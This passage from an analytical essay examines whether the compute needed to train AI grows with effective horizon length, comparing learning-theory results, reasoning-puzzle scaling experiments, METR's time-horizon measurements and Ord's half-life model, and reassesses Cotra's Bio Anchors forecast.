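Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) reached a less pessimistic result in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They proved that learning from final outcomes alone takes at most polynomially more data than learning from feedback on every step. Their proof assumes that the training data already include enough of the situations and actions that a better strategy would lead to. In Emadi's chains, the data needed to meet that condition grows exponentially.

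Even where the condition holds, polynomial growth need not be linear. Jia and colleagues guarantee only that the number of episodes needed grows no faster than the cube of their length, and the actual growth may be slower. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that learning which of n steps went wrong takes about n/log n times as many samples when using only the final answer as when using feedback on each step. For chains of 20 steps, the measured ratio was 6.7.

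### How fast the cost rises in practice

The best recent measurements come from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*. They generated logic puzzles in which a model has to work out which of four statements follows from a list of facts and rules. They controlled the exact depth of the proof and the richness of the logic, starting with plain if-then rules and adding "and", "not", "or" and "for all" one at a time. For each combination of depth and logic, they trained a 4-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning until it solved 90% of the puzzles.

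In every logic, the cost rose as a power of depth, which fitted the results better than an exponential did.

| Logic | Exponent for training steps | Exponent for FLOP | Increase in FLOP when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules only | 1.05 | 1.44 | 2.7 times |
| "And" added | 1.67 | 2.26 | 4.8 times |
| "Not" added | 1.77 | 2.26 | 4.8 times |
| "Or" added | 2.11 | 2.62 | 6.1 times |
| "For all" added | 2.60 | 3.12 | 8.7 times |

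If the hypothesis held and depth were a good stand-in for H, the exponent would be 1 for FLOP and about 0 for training steps. The exponent for steps would be about 0 because each step uses a fixed number of puzzles and, under the hypothesis, a model of a given size needs the same number of data points at any horizon. All the measured exponents are higher. Even with plain if-then rules, a model needed about twice as many puzzles to learn to reason twice as deep, and each puzzle also took more text.

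Depth is probably a poor proxy for H, though. Deeper puzzles are harder as well as longer, and when a model rarely solves a puzzle, it takes more attempts to tell whether a change to the model has helped, so H may rise faster than depth. That would keep the hypothesis viable but make it less useful, because a forecaster could not work out a task's H from its length alone. The puzzles were also small, with at most 14 levels in training for the richest logic, and the same exponents may not hold for work that takes months.

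The exponent also depended on which depths the model trained on and in what order. In the logic with "and", the exponent for training steps was 2.36 when the model trained only on puzzles of the target depth, 1.70 when it trained on an even mix of depths, and 1.33 when the depth increased gradually. If those trends continued, a tenfold increase in depth would take about 230 times as many training steps with the first method and about 21 times as many with the last. With "for all" added, increasing the depth gradually helped less, lowering the exponent from 2.60 to 2.30. Models could solve some puzzles deeper than any they had trained on, but their accuracy was close to chance at about three times the training depth.

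The architecture of language models can also increase training compute. Cotra's formula assumes the same compute, F, for every subjective second. But a standard language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the compute for a very long uninterrupted attempt rises with the square of its length. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a way to avoid this, in which the model summarises its work and continues from the summary, so no single stretch of training text becomes very long.

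### Whether forecasters can use the hypothesis

In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI concluded, with low confidence, that theory weakly supports the idea that training compute grows in proportion to horizon length, and that the experiments are inconclusive. The theoretical support comes from the variance argument that Hilton and colleagues tested and from the learning theory that favours α = 1 in Cotra's formula.

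Villalobos thought many of the measured values of α were wrong, so he did not take their wide spread as a refutation. The most careful measurement for language gave an exponent of 1, as the theory predicts, while earlier experiments had probably not used the best training settings. But he reasoned that if leading research teams could get such measurements wrong, measuring a task's horizon length must be quite hard too. The exponents are only indirect evidence about H, since they describe how data grows with model size.

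His other objection was that developers can do most of the training on shorter or easier tasks, so using the final task's full horizon in the formula would overestimate the compute. He suggested, but had not tested, splitting training into phases, each with its own horizon, and applying the formula to each phase separately. For example, next-word prediction would have a horizon of one token, and later training on human ratings would have a longer one.

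One commenter took Villalobos's main point to be that the uncertain exponents could change the compute estimate by about 15 orders of magnitude. Villalobos replied that he still thought an exponent of 1 more likely than not, and that his real concern was the multiplier for horizon length. He said that measuring this multiplier would take many experiments, which only a handful of organisations could do well, and the result would apply only to existing training methods. Estimating it from the nature of the task would probably give too high a figure. He noted that someone learning to run a company gets a lot of useful feedback in far less than months or years, but nobody knows how to divide such a job into shorter tasks and weigh them.

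He therefore saw little to gain from trying to improve on Cotra's broad ranges, except that "maybe we should lean towards shorter horizons". He reasoned that researchers had already turned many long-horizon problems into short-horizon ones, with language-model pretraining as a leading example. The commenter agreed, and said that the possibility of needing less data for long tasks was a big part of why they expected transformative AI much sooner than Cotra did. This past success is a reasonable guide for skills that people have written down or that a computer can check, but a weaker one for skills that can only be judged by their results years later.

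## How METR's time horizon differs and what it can test

Nobody has measured the effective horizon length (H) of a transformative task. Since March 2025, METR has published measurements of a different quantity with a similar name, the METR time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. At least one well-known assessment of Cotra's report confuses the two quantities.

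### How METR measures time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, and the longest takes about 30 hours. One of the shortest is to pick out the shell script from four file names. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

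Professionals with an average of five years' experience attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where no usable times existed, which was the case for 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves. Each AI then attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

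chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI's time horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

GPT-2 (2019) had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Over that period, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from this trend that the time horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

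### The newest values and their limits

Time horizons have since grown faster than the long-run trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new results, lists a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5, a few months later, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours.

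These figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and one of the paper's main authors wrote in a note for METR that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR's enlarged suite had about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours, and the strongest models failed too few of them for METR to tell where their limits lay. METR later found that excluding its public tasks cut the figure for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. In May 2026, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

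In a November 2026 update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, the best models' time horizons would reach a working month in 2027.

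The update also includes work that requires judgement, on which the models did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

The growth rate is more reliable than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

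The choice of people to time matters even more. Kwa and colleagues tried some of METR's own software issues and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI systems performed about as well as you would expect from the contractors' times. A one-week time horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take someone new to the project a week.

Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. A METR author reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates on METR's scale with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks AI could handle in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long at Google.

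### A property of training and a property of a model

H describes a training problem and, together with model size, predicts how much compute training will take. METR's time horizon describes a finished model, regardless of how developers trained it, and predicts which tasks the model can do.

Larger and better models can have much longer METR time horizons with hardly any change in how quickly feedback arrives during training. GPT-2 and GPT-4 both learned mainly by predicting the next word, so H was about one token for most of their training. Yet GPT-2 had a METR time horizon of 2 seconds, while *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which is about 120 times as long.

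How a trainer grades the work can also change H without affecting METR's measure. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. If a trainer marks each problem separately, H is at most about the amount of experience it takes to solve one problem. If the trainer reveals only the total score, the model has to work through all 1,000 to get a single piece of feedback, so H is far longer.

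METR measures horizons in human working time, whereas Cotra measures them in the model's experience. Ord guesses that an attempt at a 90-minute software task takes a million tokens, which is about 93 subjective hours at Cotra's rate of about three tokens per subjective second. If the trainer grades only the result, the model gets one piece of feedback per 93 subjective hours, which is well inside Cotra's medium-horizon range. The average horizon over the whole training run could still be very short, since next-word prediction supplies so many more data points.

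METR's measure also has a different origin. Kwa and colleagues credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo with the idea of expressing an AI's ability in human time, and cite Cotra only for a similar concept. Ngo defined a "t-AGI" as an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have time t to do a task. For a one-month AGI, t is 167 working hours. The definition doesn't address how the AI learned or what its training cost.

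### Why models fail at long tasks

The two quantities could still be connected. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project (the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*), quotes Cotra's definition of H to explain why AI systems struggle with long tasks, even though people who can write a good short program can usually write a good long one. The group attributes this to developers training AI mostly on short tasks. It guesses that the training mix might be 90% next-word prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else.

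Developers choose short tasks because such tasks take few resources and are easy to grade. A model can practise predicting the next word billions of times, but playing a billion video games at ten hours each would take ten billion hours. People need much less practice, the group argues, because they learn from fewer examples and because evolution has already prepared them for long projects. On this account, practice takes more resources when H is long, so models get little of it and have a short METR time horizon.

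The timing offers some support. AI Futures Project points out that time horizons may have started to grow faster in 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to take many steps in a row. But this training could also make a model more reliable at every step, without teaching it anything specific to long tasks.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simpler explanation that doesn't involve delayed feedback. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the task's length, and its METR time horizon is its half-life. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Halving the rate of mistakes doubles the time horizon, so a model could become capable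 of much longer tasks just by getting more reliable at short ones.

METR's results can test Ord's model, which predicts that the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues found a lower ratio, between 0.17 and 0.25. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers close enough to the prediction given the noise.

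The difference is larger for long tasks. With a ratio of a quarter, METR's curve gives an AI a 20% chance of completing a task four times as long as its time horizon, while Ord's gives 6%. The chance of failure per extra minute therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer. If models mainly lacked the skills that long tasks require, one would expect that chance to rise.

That is only weak evidence against AI Futures Project's view, though. Ord notes that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the failure rate were constant within each task, because the AI fails the hard ones early. METR's curve-fitting also exaggerates the gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons, since a few odd failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon. When METR's analyst counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes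 as a success, the ratio rose to more than a fifth.

Nguyen and Fithian's results are harder to reconcile with Ord's model, because they indicate that the risk of failure per minute of human time isn't constant. They re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily outside that range. If the failure rate were constant, an AI that completed 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 21% of 30-minute ones.

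The two explanations are compatible, since lack of practice on long tasks could be one reason models make so many mistakes per minute. Motwani and colleagues' results on chained maths problems fit the AI Futures Project's account better, because the model failed the chains far more often than it would have if its mistakes were independent. But that was a small model, and METR's suite doesn't include chains built from problems a model has already solved one by one.

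### What the growth in time horizons can test

One could test the horizon length hypothesis by comparing the growth of METR's time horizon with the growth of training compute. If the time horizon were a good proxy for H, compute should have grown about as fast as it did.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, gives Epoch AI's growth figures. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms made each unit of compute 3.0 times as effective each year, for combined growth of 10.7-fold a year. The METR time horizon doubled every 207 days, or grew 3.4-fold a year. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year. If compute grew as a power of the time horizon, these figures imply the following exponents, where 1 means that compute grew in proportion to the time horizon.

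| Growth per year | Time horizon 3.4-fold | Time horizon tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone, 3.6-fold | 1.05 | 0.56 |
| Compute and algorithms, 10.7-fold | 1.94 | 1.03 |

Two of the four results are very close to 1, but that is probably a coincidence. The hypothesis assumes fixed algorithms, so the lower row is more relevant. In that row, the exponent is nearly 2 for the long-run trend and about 1 for the recent one.

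Model size is a bigger problem, because the hypothesis is about models of a given size, while developers spent much of the extra compute on larger models and more text. Under Cotra's formula, nearly all of the growth in compute during the years when next-word prediction dominated would come from size and data, because H hardly changed. Training methods changed as well. *METR Time Horizons* links the recent pace of growth to reinforcement learning's increasing share of compute, and predicts slower growth once that share is large. Nobody measured H for any of these training runs.

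The time horizon is also an uneven scale. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An exponent relating compute to time horizons therefore depends on which part of the scale the models were crossing. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily on tasks longer than METR's.

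METR's tasks would be more useful in a controlled experiment. Researchers could train models of the same size on the same work, vary only the delay before feedback, and compare how much compute each model needs to reach a given time horizon, which would serve as the measure of performance. Such an experiment would be expensive because the models would have to be good enough to complete long tasks.

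The existing results bear on whether a transformative task needs a long horizon. GPT-6 Astra's week-long time horizon adds to the evidence that models can learn to do long projects without equally slow feedback in training. This evidence is only suggestive, because a week-long task may contain many early signs of progress and because the models did much worse on work that required judgement.

### Why the 2050s forecast is not a test of H

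Cotra's median date of 2052 now looks much too late. Alexander attributes most of the error to her assumption about algorithmic progress rather than to an overestimate of effective horizon length. She assumed that better algorithms would make compute about 30% more effective each year, but the actual figure was about 200%.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on an analysis of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a model that nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy. Cotra had said she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

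According to Alexander, Cotra expected the combined effect of compute and algorithms to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Faster algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale, and faster growth in compute for the rest. Alexander reports that when John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030. Crox corrected how fast the inputs grow, so the result doesn't depend on any new estimate of H.

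Alexander also argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's effective horizon length. The short-horizon anchor estimates the compute needed to train a brain-sized model with quick feedback, and such a model might well be able to do tasks that take months. The anchor's median estimate is 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, and six years of growth at 10.7-fold a year would bring the equivalent figure to about 1.5 × 10²⁹, nearly 70 times below the median. The absence of transformative AI so far is therefore no evidence against short horizons.

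Faster growth also makes the date less sensitive to H. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a thousandfold increase in H delays transformative AI by about three years, rather than the eight implied by Cotra's rates. A modest error in the growth rate could therefore easily hide a thousandfold overestimate of H.
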